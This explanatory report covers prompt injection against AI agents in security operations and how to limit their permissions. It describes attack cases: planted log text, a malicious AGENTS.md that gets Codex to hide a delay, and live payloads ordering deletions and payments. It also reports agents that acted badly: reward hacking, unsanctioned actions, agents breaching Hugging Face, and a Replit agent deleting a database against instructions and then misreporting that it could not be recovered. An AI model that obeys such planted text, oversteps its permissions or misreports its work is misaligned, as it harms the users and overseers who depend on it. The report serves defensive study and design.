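In *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a consultant in the SpiderLabs team at the security company LevelBlue tested the log channel on three common services. The consultant set up a model as a SOC assistant and asked it to summarise log entries. Each entry contained text that an outsider could have put there, including an instruction to change details in the summary without mentioning the change.

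The consultant first tested a web server, putting the instruction in the User-Agent header of an ordinary page request. The model's summary gave a false source address for the request, which would have sent an analyst looking for the wrong computer. The attack also worked when the instruction was in the requested URL, which an attacker could type into a browser.

The second was SSH, a service for logging in to computers remotely. This time the instruction was part of the username in a failed login, and a different model also reported the false address.

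For the third, the consultant made a failed login to a Windows machine. Windows logged all 120 characters the consultant entered as the username and another 120 entered as the domain, although documentation suggested that usernames could have at most 20, which would have left little room for an instruction. The model's summary replaced the real workstation and source address with those of a payroll workstation. It recommended checking whether somebody was intentionally using the administrator account from that workstation, and reviewing the false address for signs of compromise. An attacker could use this to keep analysts busy with a healthy machine. Microsoft told the consultant that the long fields did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing.

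The demonstrations show that an unauthenticated outsider can get text into a log and that a model may follow it, but not how often this happens. LevelBlue redacted the models' names and didn't report how many attempts it made or how many failed. Each example used a single log entry, whereas a real SOC assistant may see hundreds of entries and other evidence that contradicts the false address. The consultant warns that attackers could go on to abuse an agent's tools, but none of the three models used a tool to change anything. The evidence that planted log text can lead to commands comes from Shah's tests and Tenet's demonstrations.

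### NVIDIA's malicious instruction file

Harnesses also load some files as instructions by design. Codex and similar coding agents read AGENTS.md files, in which developers describe a project's structure and conventions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows what can happen when an attacker writes one of these files.

NVIDIA's red team wrote a malicious library and a small program that depended on it and printed a greeting. A developer then asked Codex to change the greeting. Codex worked in an isolated environment with no internet access. During the build, the library's code ran, detected that it was in a Codex environment and wrote a new AGENTS.md file. On an ordinary developer's machine, it would not have changed the project.

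The new file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program, ignore the developer's request and leave the delay out of any description of the change. Codex followed these instructions and also added a code comment in which it asked other AI systems not to mention the delay when they summarised the pull request. The attack therefore targeted both the agent that wrote the code and any agent that helped a person review it.

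According to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page, OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack added little to the risk of a compromised dependency. This is reasonable, because the library could already run code in the environment and so could have edited the program without Codex's help. NVIDIA accepts that the attack depends on this access. The agent mainly adds concealment, because the malicious change arrives as the agent's own work, with a description that matches the developer's request.

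The argument is much weaker for a SOC agent. The malicious library and Codex ran in the same environment, so the library gained little access by redirecting Codex. An intruder on one laptop controls only that laptop, while the SOC agent investigating it may have rights on every other machine in the company. If the harness loads an instruction file from the laptop, or the model follows text in an ordinary file there, the intruder may be able to affect machines that their own code could not reach.

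### From a log entry to a proposed command

Suppose the suspicious script on the laptop at the invented company with 2,000 endpoints is malware. It writes an entry to the laptop's application log that looks like an error from the backup software, with a time, a component and a fault. The entry also includes claims that the fault is known to trigger security alerts and that the documented repair is to run a maintenance script, which the intruder controls.

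The agent sensibly starts with a read-only query for recent log entries from the laptop. The harness adds the entries to the context and labels them as tool output. The context now contains the company's instruction to investigate and resolve alerts, the alert, and a log entry that appears to explain it. The model may conclude that the backup software caused the alert and generate a tool call to run the repair script.

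The console will accept this call if the agent has permission to run arbitrary scripts. If an analyst must approve the call, the stated reason will probably be that the agent is applying a documented fix. The analyst would have to open the log and question the entry to discover that the attacker supplied that reason.

Narrowing the agent's permissions changes the damage the log entry can cause but doesn't make it harmless. An agent limited to vetted scripts can't run the intruder's program, but if the entry identifies the payroll server as the source of the suspicious activity, the agent may run a vetted isolation script on that server. An agent with read-only access can't isolate anything, but it may still close the alert as a false alarm and leave the intruder in place.

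Shah ran similar tests in cloud systems instead of on laptops. The models could read logs and issue commands, but the test harness intercepted the commands before they ran. When the prompt allowed the models to fix problems, seven of the eight issued a planted command word for word in at least some trials. Shah wrote all the planted text and gave the models tools that accepted any command, so an agent with fewer rights would be harder to exploit.

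Microsoft's filter detected only one of the 32 malicious log entries and Google's detected none, although both detected the same text outside a log. Shah suggests that the timestamps, service names and error codes around the text make it look like normal operational material.

### Tracing a deployment's inputs

NVIDIA's red team advises developers to assume that an attacker can control the model's output, and therefore everything the agent does next. To identify possible attackers, a team needs to list the agent's inputs and who can write to each one. LevelBlue's consultant recommends drawing all the inputs, outputs and data flows on paper, because indirect inputs are hard to see in a system's design.

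To find the inputs that reach an agent, a team can start with the complete context from several real runs, which the harness can save. This context includes material that a design diagram may omit, such as tool descriptions and notes from earlier sessions. The team should also look for inputs that those runs did not use, including instruction files that the harness would load if they existed.

The next step is to trace each field of an input to its original author, because a single log entry can have several. In LevelBlue's Windows example, the operating system wrote the time and the reason for the failure, but the person attempting to log in wrote the username. Marking the whole log as "internal" because it came from a company server would hide who wrote the username.

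The team then records who can write to each field and what they would need in order to do so. For the invented company, part of the list might look like this:

| Input | Who can write to it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The company's instructions to the agent | SOC administrators | Access to the harness's settings |
| Usernames in failed logins | Anyone who can reach the login service | One login attempt |
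| Command lines and file names on the laptop | Its owner and any intruder | The ability to run a program there |
| Reported emails | Anyone | An employee's email address |
| Threat bulletins | The publisher, and anyone who can alter the feed | Access to the publisher's systems |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier | A software update |
| The agent's notes on earlier alerts | The agent, and anyone whose text it has read | Text in an earlier alert |

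The last row requires particular care. If an agent summarises a hostile log entry in a ticket, the ticket carries the agent's name, but an attacker may have determined its contents. A second agent that reads the ticket should trust it no more than the original entry. The same applies when a harness summarises a long context, since the summary may lose the tags that showed where each part came from.

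Finally, the team compares the list with the agent's privileges. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that has read an intruder's log entry would then have no right to run anything on the company's machines.

A SOC agent that responds to attacks can't follow this rule completely, because it has to read hostile evidence and then help act on it. But applying the rule still shows every point where an outsider's text and a powerful permission are present in the same context. Some of these combinations are unnecessary. For example, an agent that sorts reported emails doesn't need live response. Where the combination is necessary, something other than the model has to limit what the agent can do.

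The list needs reviewing whenever someone adds a tool, since each tool adds its description and results to the context. A supplier can also change a tool's description in an update, even if no one at the company has changed the agent.

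## How often agents run what they should not

A list of an agent's inputs shows where an attacker could plant text, but not how likely the agent is to act on it. Published attack success rates range from zero to 100%, largely because testers measure different things. Some report the share of models that failed at least once, some the share of single attempts that worked, and others the share of scenarios in which at least one of many attempts worked. The agents' permissions and defences also vary, so a rate means little without details of how the test was run.

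### Attacks that researchers designed

The most alarming figures come from an experiment that is now mainly of historical interest. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to get 18 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to install malware that gave its operator remote control of the machine running the agent. Each agent could run any command in a terminal and had little security guidance beyond an instruction to complete tasks "efficiently and securely".

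When the researchers put the malicious text directly in the prompt, 17 of the 18 models (94.4%) ran the malware, five of them after identifying it as malicious. The researchers then hid the text in a document that the agent would retrieve when a user asked an innocent question. Fifteen models (83.3%) ran the malware and also answered the question correctly, so the user would have seen nothing wrong. In the last test, one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent, which had the terminal. All 18 models ran it, including the three that had resisted the poisoned document.

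Each percentage is the share of models on which at least one of six versions of the malicious text worked, not the chance that a single attempt will succeed. The best single version of the document attack worked on 78% of the models. For the peer-agent attack, one version alone worked on all 18 models, so counting this way did not raise that result.

No rule or filter outside the model checked the commands, and developers have since released several generations of models. The peer-agent result still matters for anyone planning to have one agent read evidence and another run scripts.

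*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and more realistic tools. Its test environment, GrantBox, connects agents to ten working tool servers with 122 tools for jobs such as managing cloud servers, databases, email and files. The researchers generated 100 ordinary requests and 50 malicious ones, and had a model add a plausible reason to each malicious request. They ran every ordinary request five times, each time with a different malicious request planted in the material the agent would read.

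This gave 500 cases for each of four models: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3. Each model went through its cases in two modes, once choosing each step after seeing the result of the last, and once writing a complete plan before it started.

Attacks succeeded in 84.8% of the 4,000 cases. The average success rate was 90.6% against agents that worked step by step and 79.1% against agents that planned first. For GPT-5, planning first lowered the rate from 90.2% to 71.2%, probably because a plan written before the agent reads any hostile text helps it recognise a request that doesn't belong. DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse when it planned first. Planning also makes an agent less flexible when something unexpected happens, and a SOC agent can rarely plan an investigation before it has seen the evidence.

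The models were only somewhat more careful about severe actions. When it planned first, GPT-5 carried out 68% of the attacks meant to disrupt infrastructure, and some models asked for confirmation before doing something irreversible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better, but four models are too few to establish this, and GPT-5 had the lowest rate of the four when it planned first.

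GrantBox tests models that have no added defences, using attacks designed to be convincing. Its results give a reasonable idea of what could happen if a company connected one of these models to powerful tools and relied on the model's judgement, but they don't show how often a product with filters and approval steps would fail.

### Friendly Fire

In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that opposes the rapid deployment of AI agents in cyber defence, tested an attack called Friendly Fire on finished products. The attack targets an agent that reviews someone else's code for security problems, a task that security teams already give to agents.

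AI Now added a malicious program and misleading documentation to a copy of geopy, an open-source library that converts addresses to map coordinates. It then asked an agent to perform security testing on the folder. The tests used Claude Code (versions 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199) with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and Codex CLI 0.142.4 with GPT-5.5. Both agents ran on Linux without plugins or custom settings.

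The agents had broad but limited permissions. Claude Code ran in "auto mode", in which a classifier allows commands that seem safe and refers the rest to the user. Codex ran in "auto-review", in which a similar check handles approval requests that would otherwise go to a person. The developers offer both modes as safer alternatives to running the agents without restrictions.

Both agents ran the malicious program without asking the user, which let the attacker run code on the machine. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the program wasn't part of the official library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that it didn't match its supposed source code, but both models still ran it. AI Now developed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes.

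AI Now reports repeating the attack "numerous times, with success", but does not give the number of trials or failures. Friendly Fire therefore shows that current products could fail in this way, but does not establish how often they would. AI Now ended the demonstration once the program had run and did not try to break out of a sandbox, steal credentials or reach another machine. The damage in a real case would depend on where the agent was running and what it could access.

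### What developers' own tests show

Developers report much lower rates in their system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. According to TechFeed, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark it developed with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tool use and graphical interfaces.

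A single prompt injection attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0%, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The rate for 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 5.9% for Sonnet 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Switching models alone could therefore change a company's exposure to these attacks tenfold.

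The differences are even larger when the comparison includes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Gray Swan now publishes results for many developers' models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These results are awkward for a security team that wants to host its own model to keep sensitive logs inside the company.

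Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the earlier GPT-5.6. The indirect figure, about one failure in 35 attacks, matters more for an agent that reads logs. It can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.2%, because OpenAI's tests use different attacks.

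The same model can also be much more vulnerable to attack in one environment than in another, so testing only one may miss the risk. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface.

Safeguards around the model lower the rates further. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. The success rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. For Opus 5, The Space Lab reports a comparable browser figure of 3.7% without added safeguards and no successful attacks in 129 scenarios with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports the result with safeguards. If the scenarios are a fair sample of the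 attacks an agent will meet, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

### Why a low score doesn't rule out a new attack

The safeguards in that browser test were also called auto mode, like the setting in which Claude Code ran AI Now's malicious program. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 appear in both Friendly Fire and the Gray Swan benchmark, and the results are compatible even though the models resisted all 15 attempts about 94% of the time in the benchmark.

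A benchmark estimates how often a model fails against attacks like those in its test set. AI Now's attack was new, and its designers could adapt it to the target product. AI Now points out that an attacker can ask a model what looks suspicious in a set of files, change those parts and ask again. An average over 1,130 older attacks can't predict the success of an attack refined this way.

GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trains to find prompt injections, succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in only a small share of them, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). A test set built from the human attacks would have made GPT-5.1 look much safer than it was.

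OpenAI then uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its next models. GPT-Red discovered a technique that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but now fools GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. This is an improvement, but it mostly shows how the model handles techniques OpenAI already knows about. Test sets become less useful for the same reason. TechFeed reports that Anthropic replaced its previous injection benchmark after Claude models had almost stopped failing it.

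Friendly Fire also exploited the user's request for security testing by disguising the malicious program as one of the tests. A filter that looks for actions unrelated to the task would probably have missed it.

Measured attack success rates have fallen, and a successful demonstration doesn't show how often attacks succeed, so AI Now's argument that model developers can't fix these flaws could overstate the risk. Benchmark scores are useful for comparing models and for estimating how an agent will cope with copied or unsophisticated attacks. If an attacker has time to prepare for a particular product, it is safer to assume that some attack will work. OpenAI has conceded that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

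### From one attempt to many

An attacker rarely has to stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an intruder has malware on 60 laptops at the invented company with 2,000 endpoints. Each laptop raises an alert and has a planted log entry that the agent reads. If a single entry has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.995^60, or about 26%. With Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, the chance is about 11%.

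The formula also reconciles some results that seem to conflict. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% on several of OpenAI's indirect injection benchmarks, but that attacks on the same model succeeded within 15 attempts 20% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. A failure rate of 3% per attempt would grow to 37% over 15 independent attempts, so a high score on single attempts can be consistent with a result like Gray Swan's.

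Real attempts are rarely independent, and published results show how far off the formula can be. The table below gives figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
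| The same test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark (TechFeed) | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark (TechFeed) | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, and the gap widens with more attempts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose one scenario in ten has a 5% chance of failure per attempt and the other nine never fail. The average chance is still 0.5%, but after 60 attempts the attacker has succeeded in about 9.5% of scenarios instead of the 26% the formula gives, and further attempts can't raise that above 10%.

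The attempts are linked even more closely in the 60-laptop example, because the same model reads the same text each time. An entry that fails on the first laptop will probably fail on the others, and one that works may work on all of them. If the outcomes were perfectly linked, the chance of any success would fall from 26% to 0.5%, but a success would affect all 60 laptops. The expected number of affected laptops is 0.3 in both cases. A security team would probably still prefer independent outcomes, because it can recover from one bad decision far more easily than from 60.

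Learning raises the rate instead, because an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one. If the chance per attempt doubles to 1% halfway through, the chance of at least one success in 60 attempts rises from 26% to 36%. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests in which attackers either sent one message or adapted over a conversation. When attackers could adapt, GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7%, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. A ranking based on single messages can therefore be wrong about which model resists attacks better.

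Cisco tested chat models, which reply to the attacker. An attacker who plants text in a log usually gets no reply from the agent, so it is harder to learn what works during the attack. But the attacker can rehearse beforehand on a copy of the same commercial product, and then needs only one attempt against the company.

How often attacks succeed depends on both the model and the attacker's skill. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% depending on the model, and only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants Gray Swan lists ever succeeded. An average over all participants therefore overstates the threat from most attackers and understates it from the best.

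### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers have started to write text aimed at agents, although reports of attempts are much more common than reports of damage. In March 2026, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found scripts on its platform with comments addressed to the AI systems that check code for abuse. Its researchers then measured the effect of such comments in *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026). They added comments to 100 known malicious or abusive scripts and asked seven models to classify the scripts, across 18,400 calls.

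Twenty comments cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. Adding many more worked less well, because some models treated the repetition as a warning sign. The comments were most effective when they made up less than 1% of a file, which reduced detection to 53% across all the models.

File size had an even greater effect. The models detected only 12% to 18% of malicious files larger than 3 megabytes, whatever the comments said, because long stretches of harmless code hid the few malicious lines. An attacker may therefore be able to get a SOC agent to dismiss an alert without an injection, by padding the file with harmless code.

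The security company Forcepoint found ten prompt injections planted in live web pages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. One instructed agents with command-line access to delete files and folders, and another contained complete instructions for a $5,000 payment. The article doesn't identify an agent that obeyed either one.

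AI Now cites a May 2026 case in which the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, added an instruction for coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents did not. The maintainer legitimately owned the project, so checking who published the software would have found nothing wrong.

Tenet's demonstration with fake error reports is still the closest thing to a field measurement. Coding agents at more than 100 companies ran the security firm's test code, which shows that agents in everyday use will act on planted text. The demonstration doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the reports and ignored them. Successful attacks may also go unreported because the victim sees a correct answer and no sign of the extra command, as in the 2025 malware experiment.

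### Failures without an attacker

An agent can exceed its instructions even when nobody has planted malicious instructions for it to follow. Gray Swan's tracker measures a mild form of this called reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. iAfrica reports that across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. An agent with this tendency might close an alert without investigating it, or switch off a sensor to stop the alerts.

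The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has counted more serious departures from instructions. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4.5% to 14%. The safeguards were off, so these figures probably overstate the rate for a product with its protections in place.

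A much larger failure occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the findings of its investigation that August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

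The incident is closer to one large failure than to 700 separate ones, because the agents were communicating and their decisions were linked. It therefore doesn't show a 58% failure rate. The agents were also working on a hacking task, which made an attack a more natural next step than it would be for an agent that sorts alerts. The incident is most relevant to companies that plan to run many agents at once. If they treated each agent as a separate risk, they would overlook the possibility that hundreds go wrong together.

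Ordinary use has caused smaller but concrete losses. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the programming platform Replit. Although he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then told him the data couldn't be restored, but he was able to recover it.

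Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This addressed the actual weakness, which was that the agent had the access to delete live data and Lemkin's instruction was only text in its context. A less persistent user might have believed the agent's false report and given up on recovering the data.

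A single case doesn't give a rate, and developers don't publish the number of uneventful sessions needed to calculate one. A company can still work out what an assumed rate would mean. At 200 alerts a day, the invented company's agent would investigate 73,000 a year. If it took a seriously harmful action in one of every 10,000 investigations, the company could expect about seven a year.

A short pilot could not detect a problem of that size. If the agent handled 1,000 alerts without a serious error, the company could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 0.3%, which could still mean about 220 serious errors a year. The company would need about 30,000 investigations in a row without a serious error, or five months of alerts, to show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000.

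## Choosing the smallest permission that does the job

A company can do little about how often a model fails, but it chooses what permissions the agent has when that happens. The first choice is whether the agent should run anything on endpoints at all.

### Whether to grant execution

The AI Now Institute takes the strictest position. It recommends against using any agent that reads untrusted data and can also execute arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, including the machine it runs on. It extends this to agents whose output informs security decisions, and it advises organisations not to use agents in cyber defence. AI Now doubts that restrictions would help, because it expects people supervising a restricted agent under time pressure to approve whatever it proposes, so the agent ends up executing code anyway.

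In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners published guidance that allows agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest looking at alternatives first, since a company may be able to drop a repetitive task altogether.

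In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued its own, more favourable statement on agents in security work. It said they could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders" and recommended starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses, then adding autonomy and privileges as confidence grows. The agency gives no deployment results to support this assessment of their potential.

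Microsoft and OpenAI both sell agents, and their guidance assumes that companies will deploy them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to identify each agent's "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential thing it can do before someone or something else has to make a decision. Although OpenAI has an interest in wider use of agents, it would limit automated incident response to well-bounded containment actions approved in advance and leave ambiguous incidents to people.

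Refusing to use agents is also risky, because attackers use AI too. ITmedia's *「ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説」崩壊*, a Japanese trade article, describes an intrusion that Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 investigated in 2026. The attacker used AI to finish work in under 10 hours that would normally take two weeks. Suppose the invented company with 2,000 endpoints has four analysts who each work eight hours a day. At 15 minutes per alert, they can handle 128 of the 200 daily alerts. If they can't tell in advance which alerts matter, the 72 they miss will include three or four that needed action, and a fast attacker could finish before anyone opens them.

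But most of that delay comes from reading. An agent that only reads and sorts alerts could shorten the queue without running anything on a laptop, since 190 of the 200 alerts need no action. Fast execution can matter only for the other ten. In SC Media's *Hype vs. Reality* (2026), Priyesh Bansal, who leads identity and security products at Cerebras Systems, says that teams often can't carry out an agent's proposed fix immediately. They usually have to prepare a change to a production system with the engineers who know what depends on it. His point applies less to isolating a single laptop, where a delay of a few minutes could let the intruder reach another machine.

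The harm caused by a slow response is therefore a good reason to give an agent read access and perhaps one or two containment actions, but not to let it run arbitrary scripts. AI Now's rule against combining untrusted input with arbitrary code has strong experimental support, and most security teams would lose little by following it. Its wider rule, against letting agents inform security decisions, is harder to justify at a company with a backlog of alerts. An agent reads alerts imperfectly, but without it some may go unread.

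### Scoping the permission

The team starts by splitting the task into steps. In the laptop example, the steps are to collect evidence, examine it, recommend a response, stop the process and isolate the machine. The team needs this list to follow Microsoft's advice to match roles to single tasks. ITmedia reports that many Japanese companies instead treat a role as a department or job title. Under that approach, an agent with the role "analyst" would receive every right that any analyst has needed.

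Some of these steps don't need a model. The company wants the same evidence from every laptop with a suspicious script, so a fixed rule can collect it before the agent starts. The agent then doesn't need permission to collect evidence.

Each remaining step gets the weakest execution right that can complete it, on a scale from a fixed query to an uploaded binary. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists four things to limit besides the choice of tool: when the agent may use the tool, which arguments it may supply, how much of the output the model sees, and how much authority the agent can pass to another agent. For example, a tool for reading files could accept only the file named in the alert and remove passwords before returning the text.

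If two actions serve the same purpose, the team should choose the one that is easier to undo. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* gives the example of disabling unused firewall rules instead of deleting them. By the same reasoning, isolating a laptop is better than deleting suspicious files from it, because an analyst can quickly reconnect the laptop.

An agent often needs only a few specific scripts for a step that seems to require arbitrary ones. The team can identify the scripts analysts commonly ran in past cases, review them, and give the agent only those. Each script should take typed parameters, which accept only one kind of value. For example, a process ID must be a whole number, and the script can also check that it matches the process in the alert. A parameter that passes free text to a command line could let the agent run arbitrary commands again.

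The grant should also pin the script to one version by its hash, a short value computed from the file's contents. If somebody replaces the script with another of the same name, the hash won't match and the replacement won't run. The drawback is that if an unusual case calls for a script nobody has reviewed, an analyst has to run it.

The next limits cover machines, time and the number of actions. Time limits alone are a weak control on software. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who propose measuring in minutes how long a weakness stays exploitable. But agents act in milliseconds, so an agent with a five-minute credential and no cap on actions could send thousands of commands before the credential expired.

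A cap on each alert doesn't protect against failures that share a cause. If 60 laptops contain the same planted text and the agent may isolate one laptop per alert, it could isolate all 60. A second cap for the whole company, perhaps 15 isolations a day, would stop this early. But an attacker could use up that cap before beginning the real attack, so when the cap is reached, the system should call in an analyst rather than silently stop isolating laptops.

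An agent's credentials should expire when its task ends. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task instead of to a persistent agent identity. Microsoft would keep the persistent identity, which makes the agent easier to manage, but have the agent's extra rights expire. These approaches are compatible, because an agent can have a permanent account with almost no permanent rights. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an automatic expiry becomes permanent in practice.

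In a design OpenAI describes, each request creates a token that records who asked for the work and what it is for. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for a particular resource and action, and keeps them out of the model's context. If the EDR console can't issue a key for a single laptop, a separate program can hold the console's key and apply the limit. Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily cancel credentials it has already received, which is another reason to keep their lifetimes short.

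Finally, the agent must not be able to change its own rights. The Five Eyes guidance prohibits this. It also prohibits agents from passing rights to other agents without approval, unless the grant has an expiry time and a record of who granted what. On an EDR console, the agent must also not be able to change the script library, the response policies or the groups of machines they apply to.

The company should write down what it decides. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* proposes a table with one row for each security workflow. Each row records how independently the agent may act, who answers for it, where a person can intervene, what harm remains possible and when the permission expires. The paper cites a 2026 SANS survey in which 39% of organisations described their use of generative AI for security work as informal, with no policy. In such a company, the only record of an agent's rights may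 be the settings of its tools.

### Separating the reader from the actor

One agent should read the evidence, and a separate role or tool should act on it. Microsoft recommends using one role or tool to gather evidence and another to fix problems. The Five Eyes guidance suggests defining separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), Felipe Fernandez, an executive at the security company Fortinet Federal, gives similar advice to US government agencies.

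Separating the reader agent from the actor agent does little if the reader can send the actor free text. In the 2025 experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues, all 18 models ran malware when another agent passed them the command. A reader misled by a planted log entry could likewise send the actor an instruction to run the "documented repair", and the actor would have less evidence of the attack than if it had seen the log.

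The reader should therefore fill in a form with the alert's number, a verdict from one fixed list and an action from another. The attacker can still influence these choices, but the form has no field that could carry a command. The actor then no longer needs a model, because an ordinary program can check the form and carry out the action. No text in a log can make that program do something else. The company gives up some judgement, because the program will carry out a valid request even when it makes no sense.

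*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) explains why a team can't assess the two roles separately. An agent's reach includes what it can get other agents to do, so permissions that look harmless alone can be harmful together, across agents as well as within one. Parisel treats any channel between two agents as two-way, even when one seems only to give orders, because the reply can carry planted text back. If the company uses a model as the actor, the model's replies should follow a fixed form too.

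The reader component needs its own limits. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise against letting any one component combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A reader in a SOC needs the first two, so it shouldn't be able to send anything outside the company.

### Why the right size is hard to find

Companies struggle with least privilege even for ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. This is partly because a missing permission causes an error on the first day, while an unnecessary one causes no visible problem until somebody misuses it.

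An administrator can observe which rights an ordinary program uses and remove the rest. This is harder with an agent, because its next task may be different and may need a right it hasn't used for three months. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that people use agents because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start.

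One option is to choose an agent's permissions when each task arrives. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies gave people broad roles only because nobody could adjust a person's permissions for every task. An agent receives its task as text that software can process, so the software can select permissions as it assigns the work. The paper points out that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable or evasive it is.

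That argument is sound for the credential itself, but the software still has to work out what the task requires. A request in ordinary language can be ambiguous, and *Authorization Architectures* warns that a manipulated request may include more than the user intended. Microsoft has announced a feature of this kind, Dynamic Permissions, which gives an agent authority only for an approved task and only while the task requires it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* (2026) notes that risk remains because an agent with appropriate access can still read a malicious instruction.

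Choosing the smallest permission is easier in security operations than in most office work. The EDR system assigns each alert a type and a machine name, and the same types recur every day. The company can prepare a set of rights for each type and select it without asking a model to interpret anything.

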